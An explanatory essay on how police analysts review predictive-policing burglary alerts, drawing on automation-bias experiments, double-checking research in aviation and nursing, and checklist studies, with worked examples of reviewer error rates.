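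In a trial, it matters that officers don't know whether their instructions come from the software. If they knew, the software might win simply because they made more effort when following its instructions. The Baden-Württemberg operators found that patrols took their instructions more seriously when a PRECOBS alert supported them. In Stuttgart, where there had been arguments about whether a patrol was necessary, the word "alarm" was more persuasive than a remark that a lot was going on somewhere.

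A trial of this kind tests forecasting, which means choosing the most likely places from a whole city. Checking an alert is a narrower task, because the place is already given and the operator looks for something wrong with the evidence. An analyst may be worse than a computer at weighing thousands of past crimes but still be the only one who knows that the flat was empty. Software that forecasts better than analysts could still issue alerts for burglars who are already in custody. The trial's result would help a department decide who should draw up its forecasts, but not whether someone should review them.

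To measure the effect of the operator's review, researchers would have to compare results from the same alerts with and without an operator's decision. This is difficult with PRECOBS because, as Gerstner points out, officers always recognise its forecasts as forecasts and the program never runs independently of an operator. The burglary figures from Stuttgart and Karlsruhe therefore reflect the program and its operators together.

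## Why do trained people accept wrong results?

In a laboratory, researchers can give the same task to people with and without a computer's help, and decide in advance when the computer will be wrong. Much of this work comes from aviation, where pilots supervise automated systems and can check them against other instruments.

The experiments distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem, such as a burglary series, because the computer didn't report it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, for example by approving a faulty alert.

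### The flight experiment of 1999

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student completed eight flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone.

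Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told the students what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
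| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The report's discussion puts the aided students' response rate to unannounced events at 65 per cent, but its average of 2.44 misses gives 59 per cent. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six.

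The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 ordinary events, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on about a fifth of events, although people might watch such a poor aid more closely. But a reviewer's job is to catch the failures, and the aided students did much worse on those events.

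The aided students thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They followed most of its wrong instructions even though they underrated it, so blind faith doesn't explain these results. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. However, they reported this feeling after the flights, so it may have been a result of how they had worked rather than the cause.

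Professional pilots can also accept a false automated warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots knew of five other signs they could check. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, yet they said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

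A burglary analyst usually has more time than a pilot facing an apparent engine fire, but poorer evidence. The students could check the aid against gauges that were never wrong, while the analyst has mainly the same police record that the program used to produce its alert.

### Failing to look and failing to believe

People may follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the contrary evidence or see it but give it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The researchers told them how often each source was right and asked which engine they would turn off.

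Over 18 such choices, the students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. There was also no general preference for the computer in scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor. Skitka concludes that people mostly fail to look for contrary evidence, and considers this good news because a designer can make that evidence easier to see.

The scenarios may make the problem look easier than it is, though, because they showed the students the conflict and gave a percentage for each source. Operators have no figure for how often a missing television means a break-up, so they have more room to explain the evidence away.

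In *How Cognitive Biases Influence the Data Verification of Safety Indicators*, Burggraaf, Groeneweg and colleagues (2019) identified five biases in the checking of data on train driving. They use confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already thinks, to explain how such errors arise. When people consider an idea, supporting examples come to mind automatically, but counterexamples take effort. An operator who opens an alert starts with the idea that a professional burglar is at work, and may therefore give more weight to the drilled window than to the missing television.

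Burggraaf and colleagues also report that people changed their judgements when experimenters asked them for evidence against an idea. Asking for supporting evidence did not change their judgements, because people already had it in mind. For an operator, "What could make this alert wrong?" is therefore probably a better question than "Does this alert look right?"

Students in Skitka's reactor scenario also showed a bias that has little to do with computers. When one source recommended shutting the reactor down and the other leaving it on, they tended to choose the shutdown, whichever source had proposed it. The tendency was strongest when leaving the reactor on might endanger people's health. In the car scenario, it disappeared when stopping the car would put the driver at risk.

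Burglary alerts have the same imbalance. The operator can send patrols with little trouble, whereas doing nothing because of doubts about the alert could mean missing a burglary that harms someone. An operator who does not especially trust the software may therefore still lean towards approval, even without the fear of blame that some operators described.

### When faults are rare

In this research, complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. In the flight experiment, the competing task was done with a joystick. In a police station, it could be answering the telephone or finishing another report due that morning.

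People find it harder to stay attentive when faults are rare. Stuttgart's operators rejected 15 of 227 alerts in 11 months, or about one every three weeks. Four people sharing the work equally would each have checked about 57 alerts and rejected about four. We don't know how many of the 227 alerts were faulty, but an operator who approves nearly every alert has little reason to expect a problem with the next one.

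Better software can lead to worse checking. Suppose 20 of every 100 alerts are faulty and the operator catches half, so ten get through. An improved program produces only five faulty alerts, but the operator has grown less attentive and catches just one. The operator's success rate has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent, yet only four faulty alerts now reach the patrols. The police are better off overall, but the improvement came from the software rather than the review.

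Common errors can also go unnoticed. Burggraaf and colleagues cite a scan of leading genomics journals, in which about a fifth of the papers with supplementary Excel gene lists contained wrongly converted gene names. The lists presumably looked normal to most readers, just as a wrongly entered "levering" looks normal to an operator.

Time pressure makes all of this worse. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, argues that when time is scarce and reviewers have productivity targets, they start accepting results routinely instead of checking them carefully. This is consistent with the case of the analyst who hurried to confirm unvalidated entries.

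### Losing the skill to check

Even an attentive operator with plenty of time may lack the skill to recognise a bad result, especially if they have never done the analysis by hand. Skills fade over months or years, so a single flight simulator session can't measure the loss.

Aviation Today suggests that pilots who sometimes fly by hand are probably better at monitoring the computer the rest of the time. This is a plausible argument, not an experimental result. A burglary analyst could similarly work through the reports on some mornings before opening the program's alerts. This would keep the analyst in practice and might reveal a series of burglaries the program had missed.

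### Training and design

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka compared three kinds of training. The researchers told the first group that they could check the aid's instructions and the second group that they had to. The third group also had to check, and the researchers explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, respectively. Only the third group did clearly better than the others. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor adding a second crew member made a difference. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent.

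Explaining the errors therefore helped more than ordering people to check, but the best-trained group still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. Burggraaf and colleagues are more pessimistic, saying that simply telling people about biases doesn't prevent them, because people tend to think others are more susceptible. The two positions are compatible if training reduces errors without removing them. Skitka's students also flew straight after their training, so we can't tell from this result whether the benefit would last until an operator's next faulty alert, perhaps months later.

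Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it can hide the different reasons why people miss errors when using computer support. Training and new procedures are popular responses, but they don't address all of those reasons. For example, a lecture on automation bias won't give a busy operator more time or restore a skill the operator no longer practises.

Better design might help where training doesn't. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. In a study cited by Aviation Today, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots using traditional paper checklists.

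Showing more information isn't always enough to stop people from accepting wrong results. According to Tech Policy Press, explanations help when they take less effort than doing the task unaided and when users have a good reason to examine the result. The coloured fields in PRECOBS meet the first condition because an operator can see a magenta anti-trigger at a glance. Calling the officer who wrote the report takes longer, so a busy operator is more likely to skip it.

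These flight experiments are old, but their aid, like PRECOBS, gave people short prompts to accept or ignore. A newer system that writes a fluent explanation for each result might affect reviewers differently.

### Making people answer for their decisions

Another possible remedy is accountability, which in these experiments means that people expect to justify what they do, but the results are mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. A later analysis of the same data drew attention to pilots who already felt accountable, but a department can't create that feeling just by issuing an order.

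*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

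Accountability may also slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI partner, and those who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with it. The task didn't test whether they caught the partner's mistakes, so greater cooperation isn't evidence of better checking.

It also matters which decisions people have to justify. Burglary operators had to give reasons for rejecting an alert but not for approving one, which made approval easier. Requiring a one-sentence reason for each approval would make the effort more equal. Operators might soon write the same sentence every time, though, so a supervisor would have to read some of the reasons and ask about them.

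### Agreeing only when it suits

Some reviewers accept the computer's advice only when it matches what they already believe, and look for faults when it doesn't. Researchers call this selective adherence, and confirmation bias is one explanation for it. Selective adherence differs from automation bias, in which people give the computer's output too much weight. Here the weight depends on what the reviewer expects.

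Suppose a program issues 50 alerts for the north of a city and 50 for the south, with ten faulty alerts in each half. An operator who accepts everything releases all 20 faulty alerts. Another operator, convinced that professional burglars work mainly in the north, accepts all 50 northern alerts without checking. He examines the southern ones so strictly that he rejects ten sound alerts along with the ten faulty ones.

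The second operator accepts 80 per cent of the alerts, the same share as a perfect reviewer would, and stops half the faulty ones. But the north still gets patrols for ten faulty alerts, while the south loses ten patrols it should have had. The program treated the two halves equally, so the review introduced this bias.

Telling this operator to trust the computer less could lead him to reject even more southern alerts. He needs to ask the same questions about alerts from both halves of the city. A supervisor could find the pattern by comparing his reasons and rejection rates for each area, but would still have to examine some of the cases, since one area's alerts may really be less reliable.

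Selective adherence also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The Decision Lab's commentary *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?* points out that officials can cite a validated tool when they agree with it and their own judgement when they don't. Either explanation may be true in a single case, so the pattern is visible only across many decisions.

### Does human review make bad software acceptable?

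In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) draws a broader conclusion from research on how people use automated advice. He examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight, meaning a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result. These were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten documents about American risk-assessment tools.

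Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. So if lawmakers assume that a reviewer will catch the errors, he argues, they may allow governments to use faulty software without fixing it. The public gets a false sense of security, and agencies and vendors can blame the junior official who approved the result.

The experiments only partly support the first criticism. Aided students followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions but refused the rest, and training improved their performance. If an operator caught a third of 20 faulty alerts, about 13 would still reach patrols. Such a check is unreliable, but it is better than none if the operator doesn't also reject many sound alerts.

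Whether the review is good enough depends on what the police would have done without it. If they would have used the program anyway, the review prevents seven faulty alerts. If they adopted the program only because someone promised to review its results, the review helped cause the other 13. German and Swiss police kept an operator involved partly because they distrusted the software's handling of unreliable records. This fits Green's concern that review can make a weak system acceptable, though it doesn't show that the police would have rejected the software without an operator.

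Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency would have to publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the justification had passed a public review. Green doesn't want to ban all government algorithms, or to remove the reviewer and let the software decide alone.

Such a rule would have required the Dutch police to explain in advance what their prediction system was for. They discovered years later that they couldn't establish its value. The rule might also be hard to follow in practice, because a department may need to try a program before it can show that its own staff can review the results. A pilot could provide that evidence, but only if it tested the operators' decisions, which the Baden-Württemberg experiment did not do.

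## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one misses?

An analyst at one department in *Criminal Futures* described a four-eyes rule. Before the team accepts or rejects an alert, the operator must explain the intended verdict to a colleague, "no matter what". Another analyst said the team discussed its alerts every morning.

### Two against the machine

Egbert and Leese interpret these discussions as a way to set more than one person's judgment against the software's output. If a colleague shares an operator's gut feeling about an alert, the operator has less reason to fear blame for rejecting it.

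Feeling safer with a second reviewer makes operators more willing to reject alerts, but it doesn't make them better at telling which alerts are faulty. Two people working together may therefore reject more valid alerts as well as more faulty ones.

In an independent check, the second reviewer reads the record without knowing the operator's verdict and reaches their own before the two compare. Under the four-eyes rule, by contrast, the colleague hears the conclusion and the reasons for it before forming an opinion. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, calls this a primed check. In its example, a nurse asks a colleague, "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" The colleague now knows what to expect on the label and is more likely to see it there.

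*Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, which covers safety checklists in fields such as radiotherapy, advises that checks meant to intercept errors work best without the person who did the original task. But the four-eyes rule requires that person to take part. This can help, because the operator may notice a gap in their argument while saying it aloud, and the colleague may know about an arrest the operator hadn't heard of. However, the colleague also hears the argument for one verdict before looking at the evidence.

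### When both miss the same fault

If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of the faulty alerts, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss a share *p* × *p* of them. Engineers duplicate parts for the same reason. If a part fails one time in ten, it and an independent spare will both fail only one time in 100.

Two people who read the same police record will probably tend to miss the same things. The correlation *r* measures this tendency. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same alerts. The share of faulty alerts that both miss is then:

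*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The formula comes from rearranging the definition of correlation. Each faulty alert scores 1 for a reviewer who misses it and 0 for one who catches it, so the scores have variance *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation between the two reviewers' scores is the share of faulty alerts that both miss, minus the *p*² expected by chance, all divided by that variance.

In an invented example, 20 of 200 alerts are faulty, and each reviewer misses 30 per cent of the faulty ones. One reviewer alone releases six faulty alerts. If a second reviewer joins and either can reject an alert, the number of faulty alerts released depends on how correlated their misses are.

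| Correlation | Share of faulty alerts both miss | Faulty alerts released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 6 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer stops 2.1 additional faulty alerts, down from 4.2 with no correlation. The benefit falls linearly as the correlation rises, reaching zero at a correlation of 1.

Keeping reviewers apart prevents them from influencing each other, but their misses can still be correlated because they rely on the same record. Suppose that five of the 20 faulty alerts rest on plausible but wrong entries that nobody could spot from the record, and that each reviewer misses one in 15 of the others. Each reviewer still misses six on average, but two working separately would both miss about 5.07, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78. A third reviewer would hardly reduce the number of faulty alerts released.

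Measurements from other fields also show that separate attempts can fail in the same way. Nakata, in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, cites a finding that 10 to 15 per cent of errors in typed data survive double entry, in which the data are typed twice and the two versions compared. Engineers sometimes run different versions of a program side by side, hoping that one will work where another fails. According to *Reasoning about the Reliability*, the Airbus flight controls built this way have apparently never had a critical failure, but careful experiments have shown that one can't assume the versions fail independently.

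### Who can stop an alert?

In the example so far, either reviewer can reject an alert. A department could instead require both to agree before rejecting one. A faulty alert then goes out if either reviewer misses it, which happens in 51 per cent of cases (1 − 0.7²) when their misses are unrelated. Two reviewers would release 10.2 faulty alerts, compared with six for one reviewer.

Reviewers also wrongly reject some valid alerts. If each rejects 10 per cent of the 180, again independently, the choice of rule has the opposite effect on these alerts.

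| Rule | Faulty alerts released, of 20 | Sound alerts lost, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 6 | 18 |
| Either of two can reject | 1.8 | 34.2 |
| Two must agree to reject | 10.2 | 1.8 |

Giving each reviewer a veto stops 4.2 more faulty alerts than a single reviewer, but it also rejects 16.2 more sound ones, or nearly four for every extra faulty alert stopped. That is worthwhile only if sending out a faulty alert does about four times as much harm as losing a sound one. The official guidance for PRECOBS, however, favours accepting doubtful alerts. A department that follows this guidance might prefer to reject an alert only when both reviewers agree, but adding a second reviewer would then let more faulty alerts through.

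The analyst who described the four-eyes rule didn't say what happens when the two colleagues disagree. Presumably they talk until one gives way, so the result depends on who gives way and why.

In the example, two independent reviewers would disagree about 41 of the 200 alerts, roughly eight faulty and 32 sound. If they settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, they would release six faulty alerts and lose 18 sound ones on average. A single reviewer would do equally well, because tossing a coin amounts to picking one of the two reviewers at random. If discussion led them to the right answer three times out of four, they would release 3.9 faulty alerts and lose 9.9 sound ones on average. That would beat the single reviewer on both counts, which neither voting rule can do.

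This is the best argument for having colleagues talk, but it depends on the discussion favouring the better argument over the more senior person. If the junior colleague always gives way, the pair performs exactly as the senior one would alone. Disagreements also have to come to light, and some may not if the operator announces a verdict before the colleague has read the record. Nakata rates "conversational pair checking", in which two people are trained in set roles, as very accurate, but gives no measurements of its performance.

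### Less effort in company

The calculations also assume that reviewers work equally hard whether or not someone else is checking. Psychologists have found that people often try less hard in a group, for example when pulling on a rope together, an effect called social loafing. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will also check an alert might read it less carefully.

Skitka tested pairs in the flight-simulator experiment that also compared types of training. Forty-eight crews had one student and another 48 had two. In the pairs, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems as a stand-in for other cockpit duties. The pairs did no better than the lone students. Across all crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the computer aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six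 wrong instructions.

Results from professional aircrews are harder to interpret. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey) cites Mosier and colleagues (2001) as also finding no clear advantage for crews over individuals. But Skitka writes that the parallel NASA study with pilots used only two-person crews. If this is the study that Mosier and colleagues published, it included no lone pilots for comparison.

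Neither flight study shows why a second person failed to help. Skitka didn't measure how closely each student watched the instruments, so the co-pilots may have loafed or just been busy with their sums. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) measured effort in an experiment, summarised by Cymek and colleagues, in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who thought a crewmate was also monitoring the system checked it significantly less often than those who thought they were alone, and ran a higher risk of missing faults. The experiment didn't establish whether a pair would still do better than one person, because people working alone checked so often that there was little room for improvement.

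Cymek and colleagues made that comparison with 36 participants, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant. Each had three tasks, including checking an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Some participants were solely responsible for this check, while others shared it with a partner and knew that only the team's result would count. The session lasted 48 minutes and included 144 decisions.

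People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, while those with a partner each checked 85. In each pair, at least one partner checked an average of 125 decisions, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. Two people who each checked as many decisions as the lone participants, and chose them independently, would have covered about 137, so the pairs achieved roughly half the expected gain. The experiment was small, so the 13 extra decisions may still reflect a real benefit. The automated system never made a mistake, so the study measured how often people checked its decisions, not how many errors they caught.

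*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automated system failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

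If a 25 per cent drop applied to the 20 faulty alerts, each reviewer would catch 52.5 per cent of them instead of 70. If either reviewer can reject an alert, the two would release about 4.5 faulty alerts when their misses are unrelated, and about seven when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. One reviewer working alone and catching 70 per cent would release six. Two reviewers could therefore do worse than one if each puts in moderately less effort and they have a moderate tendency to miss the same alerts.

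Adding still more people may not help. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each additional person reduces individual reliability by about 15 per cent. Crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. Human Reliability describes a process that kept going wrong until seven people were checking the same thing, each probably assuming that somebody else was doing it properly. The writer admits that seven may be a slight exaggeration.

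### Hiding the first verdict

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether a second inspector should see what the first one found. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for 36 hidden letter Es that stood for tumours. Letter Fs served as harmless lookalikes. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. The partners' computers weren't connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

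In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspectors did not see the first inspectors' work. There was no sign of loafing. Pairs found 71 per cent of the Es, while people working alone found 40 per cent. The formula predicts that two people of that ability would find about 64 per cent if their misses were unrelated. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 for one person, as expected when either inspector can mark a target.

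These results suggest that the inspectors' misses were almost uncorrelated. This may be partly because every E was visible to anyone who looked in the right place, and several participants found each one. Some faults in a burglary record are not visible even to a reviewer who looks in the right place, so reviewers' misses there are probably more correlated.

The second experiment had 57 participants and showed the second inspectors marks that supposedly came from their partner but followed a script. The script marked every E correctly in the first 240 images, then left all nine Es unmarked in the last 80, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

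The second inspectors, who saw their partners' marks, spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last 80 images, the second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine Es and people working alone found 3.21, a negligible difference. Together, the pairs still found 67 per cent. When asked whether they had tried as hard as they would have alone, the second inspectors gave lower ratings than the first, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Cymek suggests that the second inspectors may have consciously chosen to check more quickly.

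Cymek found no clear advantage in either showing or hiding the first reviewer's result. Evidence from two other settings slightly favours hiding it. In earlier chemical-plant experiments with several tasks at once, second inspectors checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, but not when those ratings were hidden. In a mammography study, hiding the first result led to marginally better detection and slightly more false alarms.

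The script in the experiment sometimes failed to mark an E, but it never marked anything else, so we can't tell whether the second inspectors would have removed a false mark. This matters for the four-eyes rule because an operator who gives a colleague a persuasive but wrong reason for a verdict is in effect making a false mark.

### Double-checking on hospital wards

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow this rule and how hospitals have tried to improve adherence. They also describe a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors or less harm than a check by one nurse. That review identified only three good studies.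 One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check.

This doesn't prove that double-checking is useless. Nurses did the required check for between about half and nearly all of the doses, depending on the setting. Researchers often counted a check as done if someone had documented it, whether or not the second nurse had looked at the evidence independently.

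Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses on children's wards. According to Human Reliability's summary, nurses complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the checks were truly independent. Mandatory checks had no significant association with errors, but with so few independent checks, this is weak evidence about whether independent ones work. There were slightly fewer errors when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it. They may have done so when they were already suspicious or had more time, so the second check may not explain the whole difference.

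The consultancy's summary needs some caution because its writer used an AI system for parts of the article, and an earlier version cited a study that the system had invented. The reference looked right, but a reader discovered the problem when she tried to find the paper.

In the survey *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nearly half of the nurses agreed that two colleagues sometimes make the same error during a double-check. 28 per cent said that the check is often a superficial routine, and 18 per cent that it gives a false sense of safety. Even so, only 7 per cent thought there were too many checks.

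Poor checking has mostly practical causes. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague. On one ward, nurses joked about the "goldfish check", in which someone held up a clear bag of saline from across the room, too far away for a colleague to confirm anything except that it contained no goldfish.

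### What carries over to burglary alerts

*Criminal Futures* reports no test of the four-eyes rule. McMullan and colleagues (2023) looked for studies of two-person checks in high-risk industries outside healthcare and, according to Human Reliability, found nine, from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology laboratories, but none from policing. Overall, the studies gave no evidence that two people detect more errors than one, but most were small and used students, so they could have missed a real difference. In Cymek's later mammogram experiments, pairs did much better.

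The results of these experiments probably differ partly because the tasks differed. Pairs did best when they searched images for visible targets and had nothing else to do. They did worst when they monitored a reliable automated system alongside other tasks and shared one score. An operator who reviews alerts between telephone calls, when most of those alerts are correct, works in conditions closer to those of the chemical plant experiment.

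The experiments also paired people who had never worked together, whereas analysts know which colleagues are careful. In a document-checking study that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. A police analyst may likewise check the best operator's verdicts least carefully. That makes some sense as a use of time, but it makes the analyst unlikely to catch that operator's rare mistakes.

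Staff time is less of an obstacle for the police than for hospitals. Nurses may need a second colleague many times in a shift, whereas the two Baden-Württemberg headquarters together received fewer than one alert a day on average. A second analyst could read each record separately in a few minutes. Finding that analyst may be harder, because few people in each department could run the program and they may not all be on duty at once.

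A department could keep the discussion and still get independent opinions if both analysts read the record and wrote down a verdict with a short reason before they spoke, then discussed only the alerts they disagreed on. Keeping each analyst's verdict on file would also make individual work visible, and that visibility restored the advantage of pairs in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*.

This would also serve the rule's original purpose better. In the example, one reviewer rejects 32 alerts, 14 faulty and 18 sound, so a rejection is right only 44 per cent of the time. Two independent reviewers both reject only 11.6 alerts on average, but 9.8 of those are faulty, so their shared rejections are right about 84 per cent of the time. If later reviewers merely repeat the first one's verdict, the figure stays at 44 per cent, however many of them agree.

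## What does a checklist add to an analyst's review?

One department in *Criminal Futures* gave its operators a checklist for reviewing automatically generated alerts. Talking to a colleague can reassure an operator who has a vague objection to an alert, while a checklist can help the operator work out what the objection is.

### Six questions about a burglary

The list includes the six questions below. The book doesn't say where the operators looked for answers, so the last column gives likely sources.

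| Question | Problem it can reveal | Where an operator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the burglar target the living area, or a basement or garage? | A bicycle theft that counts as a home burglary | The reporting officer or the officer's free-text notes |
| How recent was the burglary? | A late report, with the days of highest risk already over | The date of the burglary and the date of the victim's call |
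| Roughly what time of day did it happen? | An entry such as "weekend", which doesn't help planners to time patrols | Residents and neighbours |
| Could it have been an inside job? | A quarrel, or a theft by someone with a key | Notes on the entry and the stolen goods, earlier police calls to the address |
| Did anyone see or identify the burglar? | A burglar who now has a reason to stay away | Witness statements |
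| Have the police already arrested the burglar? | An alert about someone in custody | The investigators, since the database may be out of date |

Some answers on a checklist matter much more than others. The arrest of a burglar who worked alone almost rules out a return, while a witness only makes one less likely. With a checklist, the two operators who disagreed about alerts with a witness would both have asked about the witness, but would still have disagreed about what to do with the answer.

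### One alert from start to finish

In an invented example, the software issues an alert at 10.30 on a Monday morning in December about a burglary in which someone drilled through the bedroom window of a flat and took only jewellery. Both details are triggers, but the record gives the time of the burglary only as "weekend".

The residents left at 6 p.m. on Friday, returned at 9 p.m. on Sunday and called the police immediately. The burglary therefore happened between 13.5 and 64.5 hours ago. If it happened just after they left, only 7.5 of the critical 72 hours remain, and the alert is hardly worth sending.

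The operator reads the officer's notes and finds that a neighbour fed the cat at noon on Sunday, when the window was still intact. The burglary is therefore at most 22.5 hours old, which leaves at least 49.5 hours. The operator can also recommend patrols for the afternoon and evening instead of the whole day.

The burglar entered a bedroom, so this was not a basement theft. The neighbour has a key, but someone with a key would have no reason to drill except to disguise the theft, and there is no sign of that in the notes. Nobody saw the burglar. So far, the operator has good reasons to accept the alert.

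The operator then calls the investigators. They arrested a man a few streets away at 11 p.m. on Sunday, carrying a drill and a ring that the victim has since recognised. The operator rejects the alert and writes:

"Police arrested a suspect at 11 p.m. on Sunday with a drill and the victim's ring. Investigators see no sign of an accomplice (phone call, Monday, 10.50 a.m.). The arrest is not yet in the database."

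A colleague can verify this reason with one phone call. If the victim hadn't recognised the ring, the operator would only have suspected that the police had the right man, and the official guidance would have favoured accepting the alert. Asking about arrests first also makes sense, because in this case the answer would have made the other five questions unnecessary.

### Remembering and arguing

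A checklist helps the operator remember what to look for. Most burglaries don't lead to an arrest by the next morning, so a busy operator can easily forget to ask whether anyone has been arrested.

*Criminal Futures* puts more emphasis on another function, giving operators ready-made arguments against the software. An operator who has only a gut feeling that a burglary "looks wrong" might realise from the list that the thief seems to have known where the jewellery was. That is a reason to suspect an inside job, and a colleague can examine it.

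Most of the questions prompt the operator to look for reasons to reject an alert. This offsets some of the pressure to accept doubtful alerts, but it could also lead operators to reject too many. Suppose each of the six questions raises a doubt about 10 per cent of sound alerts, independently of the others. An operator who rejected an alert over any doubt would then reject about 47 per cent of sound alerts (1 − 0.9⁶).

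A checklist may also leave out good objections, such as an operator's knowledge that burglars in a district of villas seldom return. If the form has no space for other objections, the operator may come to think only the listed ones count.

*Criminal Futures* doesn't compare alerts reviewed with and without the checklist. Researchers have studied checklists more closely in cockpits and operating theatres.

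### Checklists in the cockpit

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with its cabin pressure control set to manual. Maintenance staff had apparently left it that way. The pilots missed the setting during preflight preparations and again during two checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died when the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed.

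Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied how checklists and monitoring fail on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation from procedure he saw. He counted 899, of which 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot, and 314 involved other procedures. The pilots, or others such as air traffic controllers, corrected 18 per cent of them. They corrected 35 per cent of the deviations in other procedures, but only 14 per cent of those in checklists and 6 per cent of those in monitoring.

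| What went wrong with the checklist | Times |
|---|---|
| Pilots skipped the round of checks that should come before the list | 48 |
| A pilot answered without looking properly, or gave a wrong answer | 43 |
| Pilots omitted an item or did it incorrectly or incompletely | 42 |
| A pilot started the list at a bad time | 31 |
| A pilot worked from memory instead of reading the list | 17 |
| A pilot forgot to call for the list | 13 |

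Pilots on these airlines normally set and check the controls from memory, then use the list to verify the most important ones. When they went straight to the list, nobody checked the items that weren't on it. A burglary operator could make the same mistake by opening the checklist before reading the whole record and looking only for the six problems it covers.

Some pilots answered checklist items without looking. One captain said the doors were closed while looking down at his flight bag, although a cargo door was open. Another looked at a switch and said it was on when it was off. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, suggest that he may have seen what he expected to see. They recommend pointing to each item while answering, as one of the pilots did. An operator could get a similar benefit by writing "Sunday after noon, according to neighbour" instead of ticking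 a box to confirm that the time is known.

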